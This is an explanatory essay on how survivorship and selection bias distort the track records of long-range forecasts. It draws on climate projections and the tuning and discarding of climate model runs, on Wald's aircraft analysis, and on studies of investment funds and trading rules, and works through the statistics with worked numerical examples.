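# Survivorship and selection bias in judging long-range forecasts

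## What a forecasting track record is and how forecasts go missing from it

A forecasting track record is a set of forecasts paired with their outcomes. People use it to decide how much to trust the next forecast of the same kind. For forecasts that reach decades ahead, the record is nearly always incomplete, and the gaps are not random. A model that goes wrong early tends to lose its readers and funding, while people keep citing one that still fits. Anyone who calculates a success rate from the models still in circulation will therefore overestimate the accuracy of the whole group. This error is an example of survivorship bias, which is judging a whole group by only the members that passed a test related to success.

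In 1996, for example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected that sea level would most likely rise by almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years. It actually rose by about 9. Two Tulane University researchers led the comparison, which the university described in an August 2025 press release, *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. One of the researchers, Torbjörn Törnqvist, took the match as some of the best proof that "we can make credible projections".

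The match shows quite a lot about that one projection, because the IPCC published it in advance with a number and a date. Even so, errors in the parts partly offset each other in the total. The IPCC put the contribution of melting ice sheets more than 2 centimetres too low, about twice the shortfall in the total, so its figures for the other causes of sea-level rise must have been somewhat too high. The match shows much less about sea-level models in general, because it is a single case and a reader cannot tell from it how the others did. Projections have varied widely enough to leave plenty of room for error. *Evolution of 21st Century Sea Level Rise Projections* (2018) traces the upper projections for this century in studies that gave several estimates. They ran from 1.3 to 1.8 metres in the 1980s, from 0.6 to 0.9 metres in 2007, and from 0.5 to 2.5 metres after 2013.

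### Forecasts, projections and scores

A forecast is a statement about a later date that events can confirm or refute. It is long-range if that date is at least ten years away, the threshold used in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A forecast's due date is the date by which events must settle it, though they may settle it sooner. "A war will break out by 2040" has a due date of 2040, even if the war starts in 2031.

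A projection is a forecast that holds only if stated inputs, such as emissions or birth rates, turn out as assumed. A scenario is one set of assumed inputs, and modellers usually offer several, often without saying how likely each is. In 1988, James Hansen and colleagues at NASA used a climate model with three scenarios for future greenhouse gases. They expected scenario A to end up too high, built scenario C on drastic cuts in emissions, and called scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three".

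Three decades later, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* that scenario B had overstated the warming after 1988 by about 54 percent. Much of the excess came from the inputs, because Hansen's group had expected too much methane and too many halocarbons (a family of industrial gases). When Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming with the greenhouse effect assumed in the scenario, the model's response was consistent with observations. Scenario B therefore did poorly as a forecast of temperature but well as a test of the physics, and anyone who includes it in a track record has to say which of the two they are judging.

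A hindcast is a model's output for years whose outcome was known when the model was built. It is weaker evidence than a forecast, because modellers may have adjusted the model to fit those years. Refitting means changing a model's parameters to match data that arrived after publication, so the refitted model's output for those years is a hindcast. An ensemble is a set of model runs that differ in parameters, structure or starting conditions.

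Closeness to the outcome means little without something to compare it with. A baseline is a simple rival forecast, such as "no change" or "the trend continues". The skill score is the share of the baseline's error that the model removes:

skill score = 1 − (error of the model ÷ error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, a forecast no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. In round numbers, the sea-level projection was 8 centimetres and the observed rise was 9. A "no change" baseline misses by 9 centimetres and the projection by 1, so the projection scores 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. If someone in 1996 had extended the older trend and arrived at 6 centimetres (an invented figure), that baseline would have missed by only 3, and the same projection would score 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Hausfather and colleagues scored old climate models against "no change".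 The warming trend in Hansen's scenario B was 54 percent too steep, so its error was a little over half of the baseline's, and they gave it a score of 0.48.

A high score also does not show why a model did well. The geochemist Wallace Broecker predicted in 1975 that a natural cooling would soon give way to warming. His temperature projection scores 0.85, yet he later discussed it in a paper titled *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons* (Broecker 2017). Hausfather and colleagues point to two errors that offset each other in several models of that decade, including his. The modellers ignored the time the oceans take to warm up, which made temperatures respond too strongly, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the warming influence too weak. A post on the climate science blog RealClimate (2019) describes even the success of J. S. Sawyer's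 1972 projection, the most accurate of the early ones on both temperature and inputs, as "somewhat fortuitous".

The usual test for forecasts with stated probabilities is calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match the frequency with which the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70 percent chance, about seventy of them should happen. Good calibration doesn't always show skill, since anyone can achieve it on coin tosses by giving heads a 50 percent chance every time. But without stated probabilities, a count of correct forecasts is hard to interpret. Open Philanthropy points out that being right half the time means something very different for a forecaster who claimed 90 percent confidence than for one who claimed 50 percent. Long-range forecasters have rarely stated probabilities.

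### Wald's aircraft and the missing denominator

The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. American officers wanted to protect the parts of their planes that had the most hits when they returned from combat. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, assumed that enemy fire struck all parts of a plane evenly. If so, the parts with few holes on returning planes are those where a hit tends to bring the plane down. The popular version, in which Wald talks the officers out of their plan, goes beyond the evidence. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, could trace the story only to Wald's technical memoranda and some brief remarks by his colleague W. Allen Wallis. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, found that Cameron Moll made the famous picture of a plane covered in red dots around 2005 and showed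 it in talks on web design.

The memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald 1980), contain a made-up example of the reasoning. Of 400 planes, 359 return. The engines take up 27 percent of the surface but only 19 percent of the hits on the returning planes. If q is the chance of surviving one hit, and earlier hits do not change it, then the planes that returned with two hits are a fraction q² of all the planes that took two hits, those with three hits are a fraction q³, and so on. Dividing each count by its fraction gives the number of planes that took that many hits, and these numbers must add up to the 400 planes minus those that returned without a hit. Only q = 0.85 satisfies this. Wald then multiplied q by 19/27 for the engines and found that a hit there downs the plane 39 percent of the time,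 compared with 5 percent for a hit on the fuselage.

The method works because Wald knew that 400 planes had set out. For long-range forecasts that number is usually missing. The rate that people quote is

hits still visible ÷ forecasts still visible

and the rate they want is

all hits ÷ full set of forecasts

where the full set means all forecasts of a given kind that people made in a given period, whether or not anyone can still find them. Suppose that modellers publish 200 forecasts and 40 come true, a success rate of 20 percent. Decades later a reader can find 36 of the 40 hits but only 32 of the 160 misses. The visible rate is 36 out of 68, or 53 percent, although the reader has judged every one of those 68 forecasts correctly. Loss alone does not do this. If half the hits and half the misses had vanished, the visible rate would still be 20 percent. The distortion comes from misses disappearing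 faster than hits.

The bias can also work in the opposite direction, when spectacular failures become famous and people forget the dull forecasts that came true. Selection bias, the wider term for both, means judging a group by a sample whose membership depends on the thing being measured. Most arguments for and against long-range forecasting suffer from it. Open Philanthropy found that writers who think such forecasting is feasible list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while those who think it is hopeless list a few that failed badly.

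### Choosing a model and judging a practice

Forgetting a bad model is fine when the aim is the best forecast today. An engineer who needs a sea-level figure for 2060 should use the best model available and ignore the ones that failed. Climate scientists do much the same. Hausfather and colleagues describe virtually all the old models they scored as obsolete for practical use. They scored these models because only old models have decades of later observations to check against.

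Forgetting abandoned models becomes an error when someone wants to know how often models of a certain kind succeed. The engineer faces that question as soon as a new model appears. It has no record yet, so apart from its content the best guide is how earlier models turned out, counting each from when it was new and including those since abandoned. The abandoned models matter even though nobody relies on them now, because people once did, or might have, and could not tell at the time which models would last, and users of today's models are in the same position.

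Finance has a well-studied version of the problem, though over days rather than decades. Technical trading rules are recipes for buying and selling based on past prices, and one well-known study had found that all 26 rules it examined beat holding cash. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1998), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, doubted that such a result could be taken at face value, because investors had tried many rules over the years. The lucky ones drew attention and entered textbooks, while most of the rest were forgotten. Even a careful researcher who tests only a few well-known rules therefore inherits a selection that others have already made.

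To correct for this, they rebuilt the set of rules from which the popular ones might have come. They assembled 7,846 rules, ran them all on a century of Dow Jones index prices, and tested whether the best one had done better than the best of so many could be expected to do by luck. Some rules passed this test for the years up to 1986, but there was little evidence that any did so in the following decade. Restoring the full set therefore did not overturn the older result, which was weakened mainly by the new data.

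If a forgotten trading rule is mechanical, anyone can run it on old prices and see what it would have earned. There is no similar way to recover a forecast that someone made in 1970 but never wrote down.

### Why long horizons make it worse

A weather forecaster finds out every day whether a forecast was right, but someone who makes ten-year forecasts one after another finds out only four times in a forty-year career, so their record could owe a lot to luck. Because the wait is so long, people are also tempted to judge forecasters on whichever forecasts have already come due. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but when he published his results in 2005, none of the 25-year forecasts and only a few of the ten-year ones had come due. As Open Philanthropy explains, his scores for "long-term" forecasts are mostly for forecasts of three to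 five years.

Forecasting methods and statistics can change before a long-range forecast comes due, which makes a track record harder to judge. The IPCC based the main temperature projections in its first three reports on simple models, and from the fourth report on it used the average and spread of many complex ones, so its record covers more than one forecasting method. A forecast from 1967 put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. Researchers who later checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Other forecasts were too vague from the start. One from 1964 predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Its accuracy depends on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Forecasts like these tend to drop out of the count because nobody can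 mark them right or wrong.

Often nobody checks how a long-range forecast turned out. Open Philanthropy found no sign that the people who ran or funded even the most prominent long-range forecasting studies had ever gone back to do so.

A forecast can disappear from the record at several points. Modellers may discard a run before anyone else sees it, or revise a published model until its first version is hard to find. Readers may stop citing it. Its author may leave the field, leaving nobody to update it or answer for it. Whoever scores the forecast also chooses when to score it, so a model that would have failed five years later can still be recorded as a success.

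## How models without skill can match events for decades

A model can stay close to events for 20 years even if it is wrong about what drives them. How often this happens depends on how many such models people build and how likely each one is to stay close by luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that modellers in some field publish 200 models. Twenty are sound, meaning they get the main causes of the outcome about right, and each has an 80 percent chance of staying close to events for 20 years. The other 180 are unsound, and each has a 15 percent chance.

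On average, 20 × 0.8 = 16 sound models and 180 × 0.15 = 27 unsound ones survive, so 37 percent of the 43 survivors are sound. If the 157 failures have been forgotten, the visible record is 43 successes out of 43, when the true record is 43 out of 200, or 21.5 percent.

The share of sound models also follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

odds that a survivor is sound = odds before the test × (chance that a sound model survives ÷ chance that an unsound one survives)

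Before the test, the odds that a given model is sound are 20 to 180, or 1 to 9. The ratio in brackets is 0.8/0.15, or about 5.3, so the odds after twenty years of agreement are 5.3 to 9. This raises the probability that the model is sound from 10 percent to 37 percent. The agreement is useful evidence, but a survivor picked at random is still more likely to be unsound than sound.

### More models and stricter tests

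The share of survivors that are sound doesn't depend on the total number of models, as long as the mix stays the same. If 2,000 models included 200 sound ones, 430 would survive and the sound share would still be 37 percent. But unsound models are usually easier to produce, so a field that grows quickly may add mostly those. The table shows the effects of adding mostly unsound models and of making the test stricter.

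| Models | Test | Sound survivors | Unsound survivors | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sound, 180 unsound | original | 16 | 27 | 37% |
| 20 sound, 80 unsound | original | 16 | 12 | 57% |
| 20 sound, 1,980 unsound | original | 16 | 297 | 5% |
| 20 sound, 180 unsound | tolerance cut from 5% to 1% | 4.0 | 5.4 | 43% |
| 20 sound, 180 unsound | original, plus a second independent test | 12.8 | 4.1 | 76% |

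Tightening the tolerance helps little. If "close" means within 5 percent and errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, the survival chances of 80 and 15 percent imply a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 4 percent for sound models and 26 percent for unsound ones. Cutting the tolerance to 1 percent rejects four-fifths of the sound models and raises the share of survivors that are sound only to 43 percent. Going below 1 percent barely changes that share, because within so narrow a band, which sound models pass is mostly luck.

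A second independent test with the same odds raises the share of sound models among the survivors much more, to 76 percent. This test could be an unrelated outcome that the same models also predicted.

These figures are averages, and they can mislead when models share assumptions. If all 180 unsound models rest on the same mistaken idea, they may well pass or fail together. If they do, there is an 85 percent chance that only the 16 sound models survive, and a 15 percent chance that 196 models survive, only 8 percent of them sound. Agreement among many surviving models is weak evidence if they all share an assumption.

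The number of models also matters to someone who has come across a single impressive one. Suppose an unsound model has a 1 percent chance of passing. With ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. With 180, it is 84 percent. Formal tests, like the one Sullivan and colleagues applied to trading rules, can correct for the number of models tried.

### What survival says about the next twenty years

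Most users care more about whether a model will stay close to events from now on than about whether it is sound. If the next 20 years are a fresh test with the same odds, about 17 of the 43 survivors, or 39 percent, will pass it. That is far below the survivors' visible success rate of 100 percent, but well above the 21.5 percent for all models when they were new.

Whether the next 20 years are a fresh test depends on where the models' errors come from. Suppose the errors of a large group of models at year 20 are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 10 percent. If people keep only the models within 5 percent of the outcome, they keep 38 percent of them.

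In one case, each model has a fixed error in its growth rate. The standard deviation of that error must be about half a percentage point a year, which adds up to 10 percent over 20 years (ignoring compounding). A model survives if its growth rate is off by less than a quarter of a point, which puts its total error below 5 percent at year 20. That error doubles by year 40, so every survivor is then within 10 percent, compared with 38 percent of the whole group.

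In the other case, each year adds a random error that is independent of earlier ones. The variances of independent errors add, so a yearly standard deviation of 10/√20, or about 2.2 percent, grows to 10 percent after 20 years. Between year 20 and year 40, every model picks up a further error with a standard deviation of 10 percent, however well it did before. A survivor that was exactly right at year 20 has a 68 percent chance of being within 10 percent at year 40, and one that only just survived has a 62 percent chance. The average over all survivors is 66 percent, compared with 52 percent for the whole group.

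Survivors do better in this second case only because they start the next 20 years closer to the truth. If someone reset every model to the correct value at year 20, the survivors and the rejected models would do equally well from then on. With fixed errors, the survivors would still do better after a reset, because their growth rates are closer to the true one.

Many real models probably have both kinds of error. The middle row of this table is for a model in which each kind contributes half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) at year 20.

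| Source of error | All models within 10% at year 40 | Survivors within 10% at year 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed error in the growth rate | 38% | 100% |
| Half fixed, half accumulating | 44% | 70% |
| Errors accumulating at random | 52% | 66% |

Surviving adds 62 percentage points to a model's chances if errors are fixed, 26 if they are mixed and 14 if they accumulate. Survival predicts future accuracy better when errors are more persistent. Even with fixed errors, only about half of the survivors are still within the original 5 percent at year 40.

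A wrong value for a physical constant, such as how strongly temperature responds to greenhouse gases, behaves much like a fixed error. Errors caused by wars, new policies or changes in taste are more likely to accumulate. Neither calculation covers a worse possibility, which is that a model may fit only because something it leaves out has stayed constant or because two of its errors have cancelled out. When the missing factor changes or the errors stop cancelling, the model can go wrong quickly after decades of agreement, as happened with some population forecasts that people had praised for their accuracy.

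### Why twenty years of data are not twenty tests

A model that matches 20 annual figures in a row on a smooth trend has passed far fewer than 20 independent tests. If a population model is 3 percent too high this year, it will probably be about 3 percent too high next year, so the second comparison adds little to the first.

In the fixed-error case, a model within 5 percent at year 20 was within 2.5 percent at year 10 and closer still before that, so any model that passes the last annual check has also passed the other nineteen. The chance of passing all 20 checks is therefore 38 percent, the same as the chance of passing the last one. If the checks were independent and each year's chance of passing were unchanged, only about 1 model in 5,000 would pass them all. A reader who treats the record as 20 independent successes will badly underestimate how often it happens by luck.

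Statisticians often adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size, which is roughly the number of independent observations that would carry as much information:

effective number = n × (1 − φ) ÷ (1 + φ)

Here n is the number of yearly observations and φ is the correlation between one year's error and the next. If φ is 0, twenty years count as 20 tests. They count as about seven if φ is 0.5, about two if it is 0.8, and about one if it is 0.9. The formula assumes that the influence of an error fades steadily over time, so it is only a rough guide when errors don't fade at all. By this formula, the three decades over which the IPCC's 1996 sea-level projection held up are closer to one test than to thirty.

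Polson and Scott (2012) used company profits in *Good, Great, or Lucky?* to show that the adjustment can change conclusions a great deal. They tested 37,014 listed companies, each with at least five years of data, to find those that had systematically earned a higher return on assets than similar firms. They first treated each year as independent. On that assumption, at most 1,076 firms had a better than 90 percent probability of being truly superior. But a firm's resources carry over from year to year, so a lucky firm can look excellent for years. When Polson and Scott applied the formula above to each firm, the number fell to 262.

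They also checked nine popular books on business success. The books discussed 209 of the tested firms, some of them as warnings, and only 9 of those firms were among the 262. Most of the supposedly great companies had records that luck could explain.

One remedy is to score a forecast's yearly changes instead of its level. Where errors accumulate at random, each year's change brings a new, independent error, so 20 years provide 20 tests. But if the outcome follows a smooth trend, a baseline that assumes the trend will continue passes those tests about as well as a model that explains the trend. Correctly predicting a change that the baseline would miss is stronger evidence of skill.

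### Investment funds with no skill

Economists have studied the effects of survival most closely in investment funds, which report their returns regularly and often close when they do badly. In *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997) name forecasting services as another group in which competition removes the weaker members.

Several studies had found that funds that did well in one period tended to do well in the next, which looks like skill. In *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (1992), Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues showed that the same pattern can appear among funds with no skill if the losers drop out of the data and some funds take bigger risks than others. They concluded that this effect could be strong enough to explain the earlier findings.

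In an invented example, 100 cautious funds finish each year either 1 point ahead of the market or 1 point behind, and 100 bold funds finish either 10 points ahead or 10 behind. A coin toss decides every result, and any fund that falls more than 5 points behind in a year closes. After two years all 100 cautious funds remain, but only 25 bold ones, all of which won twice. Among the remaining funds, the first-year winners are 25 bold funds and 50 cautious ones, and they beat the market by an average of 3.3 points in the second year. The first-year losers are 50 cautious funds, which on average match the market in the second year, so a first-year win seems to predict better results even though chance decided both years.

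In *Survival*, Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995) found a related effect in securities generally. Looking only at those that survive creates a false link between risk and return.

Brown and colleagues ran a more realistic simulation, which Hendricks and colleagues repeated closely with the same parameters. It follows 600 funds for four years. Each fund earns a safe return of 7 percent, plus its share of the market's gains or losses, plus a random gain or loss that tends to be larger for funds whose holdings differ more from the market. No manager has any skill. The worst 10 percent of funds disappear at the end of each year, 60 in the first year and 54 in the second, which leaves 393 after four years. Hendricks and colleagues ran this 5,000 times and split the survivors into halves by performance. The better half went on to do better again, about as strongly as in the original.

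When the survivors were split into eight groups instead, the worst group in one year did better the next year than the groups just above it, so the graph was J-shaped. This happened because funds that survive a very poor year tend to be high-risk, and high-risk funds that survive do well on average in their other years.

Hendricks and colleagues used this to tell real persistence from the false persistence that survival creates. In the real fund data they had studied earlier, later performance rose almost steadily from the worst group to the best, without the J shape. They measured the difference with a statistic that should be negative if survival alone explains the pattern and positive if performance really persists. In simulations without skill, fewer than 5 percent of the values were above zero, while the value for the real funds was 3.06. They concluded that some persistence was real,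 at least over short periods.

Later work suggests that the false persistence is smaller than Brown and colleagues thought. Carpenter and Lynch (1998), in *Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects in Measures of Performance Persistence*, simulated funds that resembled the American industry. When funds closed after a single bad period, false persistence appeared, but it was never as strong as the persistence found in recent studies of real funds.

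They also found that the bias can reverse if funds close based on their results over several periods. Suppose all funds take the same risks and close only after losing two years in a row. Every remaining fund that lost in the first year must have won in the second, while only half of the first-year winners won again, so past losers look like the better choice.

American funds seem to fit this pattern better. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues found in *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002) that dropping closed funds from their data made persistence look weaker. Brown and Goetzmann also found persistence in *Performance Persistence* (1995), using a sample largely free of survivorship bias, though it came mostly from funds that lagged the market. So although removing losers can create an appearance of skill, as the 1992 paper showed, it probably does not explain most of the persistence in American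 funds. For forecasting models, too, the effect should depend on whether people abandon a model after one bad miss or after a long run of poor results.

### How large the bias is in fund returns

Survivorship has a clearer effect on average returns. Carhart and colleagues collected data on 2,071 American share funds that operated between 1962 and 1995, 725 of which had disappeared by the end. On average, 3.6 percent of funds disappeared each year, mostly through mergers and liquidations. These funds had underperformed the survivors by about 4 percentage points a year.

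They then calculated how much a researcher would overstate returns by using only the funds that still existed at the end of a sample. The answer depended on how many years the sample covered:

| Length of sample | Overstatement of annual return |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.07 percentage points |
| 5 years | 0.37 |
| 10 years | 0.66 |
| 20 years | 0.94 |
| 34 years | 1.06 |

The bias grows with the length of the sample because funds tend to close after several poor years. A fund's return in the middle of a long sample counts toward several later reviews of its recent performance, and each review removes some of the funds that did badly that year. A return from the final year has been through only one review. As the sample gets longer, the less biased final years make up less of the average, and the bias levels off at about 1 point a year. If funds closed after a single bad year, the bias would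 be the same for samples of any length.

A recent estimate for shares in small Indian companies is much larger. Ranse (2025), in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, compared the 252 current members of a stock index with 1,437 companies that had apparently belonged to it since 2016. The current members returned 26.2 percent a year and the full group 21.2 percent, a difference of almost 5 points. The figure is rough because the stock exchange does not publish past membership, so Ranse had to infer it from the value of shares traded. Not every departure was a failure, since about a third of the companies had left because they had grown too large for the index.

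### Where forecasting models differ from funds

These percentages can't be applied directly to long-range forecasts. Fund researchers have a fairly complete list of the funds that existed, although even Carhart and colleagues could find no returns for 53 of the funds on their list. Nobody keeps such a list of forecasts, and accuracy is only one reason people remember a forecast.

A fund also produces a new return every month, and luck in one month carries over to the next much less than a model's errors do. Luck therefore has less influence on a fund's record than on a forecaster's record of the same length.

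Forecasts are easier to evaluate than funds in one respect, because a forecast that people abandoned after ten years can still be scored at year 40 if someone kept the numbers. A closed fund has no later returns, so nobody can observe how it would have done. Carpenter and Lynch found that this affects measures of persistence even in data that include every closed fund.

But a fund cannot change the returns it has already earned, while modellers can revise a forecast or choose which runs to publish.

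## Model runs discarded before publication

Modellers usually run a model many times before they publish, and readers see only a few of those runs. Modellers can discard a run because it matches the past badly, but not because it gets 2050 wrong, so later observations are still a fair test of the published forecast. Discarding runs does more harm to hindcasts and to the range of projections. A hindcast may match the past only because modellers tried settings until one did, and if they drop the runs that look extreme, the published range will be too narrow. Both effects are easy to see in climate modelling, where several groups have described what they discarded.

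### How a climate model is built and tested

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into cells typically 25 to 300 kilometres wide, which is too wide to show individual clouds. Modellers therefore represent clouds with approximate formulas containing numbers, called parameters, that are often hard to measure. One parameter is the speed at which ice crystals fall. If they fall faster, fewer ice clouds form in the model, so the simulated Earth absorbs more sunlight and loses more heat to space.

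Climate modellers tune a model by adjusting its uncertain parameters until it resembles the observed climate. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) describes three stages. Modellers first tune the formula for a single process, then a whole component such as the atmosphere, and finally the full model with atmosphere and ocean connected. The most common target is the balance between the energy the Earth receives from the sun, about 340 watts per square metre, and the energy it sends back. An error of 1 watt per square metre changes the global temperature in a full model by about 0.5 to 1.5°C. In a 2014 survey, 22 of 23 modelling centres said they adjusted parameters to get properties like this right.

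The deep ocean responds slowly, so modellers let the full model settle before they use it. This spin-up takes hundreds to thousands of simulated years, or weeks to months of real time. Modellers also do a control run, holding greenhouse gases and sunlight constant, often at about their 1850 levels. If the temperature keeps rising or falling, the model has drift, which a reader could mistake for an effect of greenhouse gases. Once the drift is small, modellers simulate the period since 1850 and then the future.

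They can reject something at each step:

| Step | What modellers check | What they may reject |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Energy balance, clouds, rainfall | Parameter settings |
| Spin-up and control run | Drift under constant conditions | Unstable versions |
| Simulation of the past | Match with observed warming | Versions that warm too much or too little |
| Use by other researchers | Agreement with other evidence | Whole published models |

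When a model fails a check, modellers often go back to tuning it. At NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, for example, they have often reduced a large initial drift by changing how the model's ocean mixes, according to Schmidt, Bader and colleagues (2017), in *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six U.S. modeling centers*.

### An experiment that counted its rejected runs

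In *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response*, Stainforth, Aina and colleagues (2005) studied how much a model's climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles, depends on its parameters. They varied six parameters that affect clouds and rain in one British model, giving each two or three values that experts considered plausible. Members of the public ran the simulations on their home computers.

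Each simulation had three phases of 15 years. In the first, the sea surface temperatures were fixed, and the program calculated how much heat ocean currents would have to bring to or remove from each place to keep them there. The second phase was the control run, in which sea temperatures could change but the heat carried by currents could not. In the third, carbon dioxide doubled. Fifteen years is too short for the full warming to appear, so Stainforth and colleagues estimated it by fitting a curve:

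warming after t years = S × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here S is the sensitivity and τ measures how slowly the model responds. If τ is 10 years, the model completes 78 percent of its warming in 15 years.

They reported how many simulations remained after each cut:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Simulations analysed | 2,578 |
| Without duplicates, which they had sent out to check the computers | 2,017 |
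| Without unstable or corrupted runs | 1,148 |
| Model versions, after averaging runs with the same parameters | 414 |
| Without six versions that cooled when carbon dioxide doubled | 408 |

The largest cut removed 869 runs, or 43 percent of the unique ones. A few had corrupted data, such as values that jumped from around a hundred to around a hundred million. The rest had drifted by more than 0.02°C a year over the last eight years of the control run. That is 2°C a century, about as much as the least sensitive versions warmed in total. Stainforth and colleagues attributed the drift to the model's simplified ocean, whose currents cannot respond to changes in the atmosphere. They had good reason to exclude these runs, because they measured sensitivity as the difference from the control run, and a drifting control run gives no fixed starting point. The rule also does not depend on what happened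 after carbon dioxide doubled, so nobody could have used it to pick a preferred answer. It could still shift the results if versions that drift tend to be unusually sensitive or insensitive.

The exclusion of the six cooling versions deserves more suspicion because it was based on their results. Stainforth and colleagues again attributed the cooling to known limitations of the simplified ocean, which is plausible. But no matching rule removed versions that the same fault may have made warm too much. Excluding only six versions affects little besides the lower end of the range.

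The remaining 408 versions had sensitivities from 1.9 to 11.5°C, more than twice the range of the models in the IPCC's 2001 report. Most were close to the original model's 3.4°C, and 4.2 percent were above 8°C. Stainforth and colleagues acknowledged that these percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on which parameters one varies. When they left out all versions with a changed entrainment coefficient, which controls how strongly rising air in clouds mixes with the air around it, none of the rest exceeded 8°C. The choice to vary that coefficient, made before any runs, affected the upper end of the range more than removing the six cooling versions affected the lower end.

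Readers can check this because the British data archive CEDA holds all 2,578 simulations with the settings of each. Five parameters could take three values and one could take two, which allows 486 combinations, and the 414 stable versions cover 85 percent of them. Readers can look up which of the other 72 drifted and which nobody ran, or repeat the analysis with a different limit on drift.

### Tuning leaves less of a record

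Tuning can also involve hundreds of runs, but modellers seldom publish the settings they reject. *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model* (2025) describes a manual tuning that varied 13 parameters and used about 300 simulations. Hourdin and colleagues note that the previous international comparison of climate models did not require centres to document their tuning. They suggest that many modellers regard tuning as tinkering that isn't worth recording, and that some may fear giving arguments to people who reject climate projections. Gavin Schmidt of NASA disputed on RealClimate in 2016 that this fear was widespread, since modellers had discussed tuning in many papers.

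The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg has been unusually open about how it tunes its climate model. In *Tuning the climate of a global model* (2012), Mauritsen, Stevens and colleagues presented three plausible tunings and found that the choice between them affected climate sensitivity less than they had expected.

In 2013 the institute's modellers corrected some programming errors in the next version of the model and found that its sensitivity had roughly doubled, to about 7°C. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) explain in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* that the modellers set out to lower it to about 3°C because the previous model had already warmed more than the real world during the twentieth century. They discussed rejecting any version with a sensitivity above 4°C and would probably have rejected any below 2°C. They could test a setting in one night by running only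 the atmosphere, once with normal sea temperatures and once with seas 4°C warmer, and comparing how much energy it lost to space. The most effective change was to make shallow clouds mix more with the surrounding air, and the final model had a sensitivity of about 2.8°C.

In a comment on RealClimate, Mauritsen called the 7°C version "a damn good model" by the measures the team had used, with smaller errors than any earlier model from the institute. The team rejected it despite its good match to the present climate because they expected it to overstate past warming by a factor of about two, though they had not run it over the historical period. The expectation was reasonable, and they published their limits along with notes on the settings they tried. If they had not published these, readers would have seen only a model with moderate sensitivity that matched the past very well.

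It is unclear how often modellers discard runs before publication. An article in *Science* stated that nearly every model had been calibrated precisely to twentieth-century records, "otherwise it would have ended up in the trash". Schmidt objected that the models in the previous comparison had simulated from 0.25 to 1.17°C of warming over that century, which is far too wide a range for precise tuning. A reviewer also asked whether any of six American centres had ever discarded a working model version because of its climate behaviour, and Schmidt and his co-authors replied that they knew of no such case (Schmidt 2017, *Response to reviewers*).

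That answer is evidence against large-scale discarding, but it doesn't show how much selection occurs. Modellers who change their approach during tuning, as those in Hamburg did, may never have a finished version to discard. In the 2014 survey, 35 percent of centres rated twentieth-century warming as very important or decisive in developing their models, while 30 percent did not consider it at all. Hourdin and colleagues warn that if all centres tuned toward the same targets, their models would agree more closely but the results would be no more certain. They recommend that centres publish two or more versions of a model that differ only in tuning.

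### Rejecting settings by a stated rule

History matching is a way of tuning that keeps a record of what it rejects. Modellers give up looking for the single best setting and instead rule out the settings that are clearly unacceptable. Full runs are slow, so they run a limited number and use the results to train an emulator, a statistical model that quickly predicts what the climate model would produce at other settings and how uncertain that prediction is. They then calculate for each setting:

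implausibility = |observed value − predicted value| ÷ √(emulator variance + observation variance + model-error variance)

The last variance allows for faults in the model that no setting can fix. Modellers commonly reject any setting with an implausibility above 3, run new simulations among the remaining settings, and repeat.

Suppose the observed value is 240 watts per square metre and the emulator predicts 252. If the three standard deviations are 2, 2 and 3 watts, the implausibility is 12/√17, or 2.9, and the setting is kept, though later tests could still reject it. If the modellers assume a model error of 1 watt instead of 3, the implausibility is 12/3, or 4, and the setting is rejected. The method still depends on judgment, but other researchers can see that judgment and change it.

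Yamazaki, Rowlands and colleagues (2013), in *Obtaining diverse behaviors in a climate model*, used a related approach on a later version of the volunteer experiment. They sent out about 10,000 combinations of 33 parameters, and 8,052 runs returned valid data. They then used an emulator to choose 20,000 new combinations expected to produce energy flows close to satellite measurements. The table gives the estimated sensitivities at different levels of strictness, with the main international set of models from that period for comparison.

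| Group | Range of sensitivity |
|---|---|
| First set, unscreened | 2.0 to 9.6°C |
| New set, within the 99 percent confidence region of the measurements | 2.0 to 8.6°C |
| New set, within the 20 percent confidence region | 2.4 to 7.3°C |
| International set of models | 2.0 to 4.5°C |

Even strict screening on the energy balance left a much wider range of sensitivities than the international set has, so the energy balance alone can't explain that set's narrow range. Modellers may also have had other good evidence against high sensitivities, started from similar designs, or avoided versions that looked extreme.

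### The "hot" models

In CMIP6, the latest completed round of the international comparison, centres did publish models with high sensitivities. About 18 percent had a sensitivity above 5°C, and 27 percent were more sensitive than any model in the previous round. These "hot" models include CanESM5 from Canada and UKESM1 from Britain.

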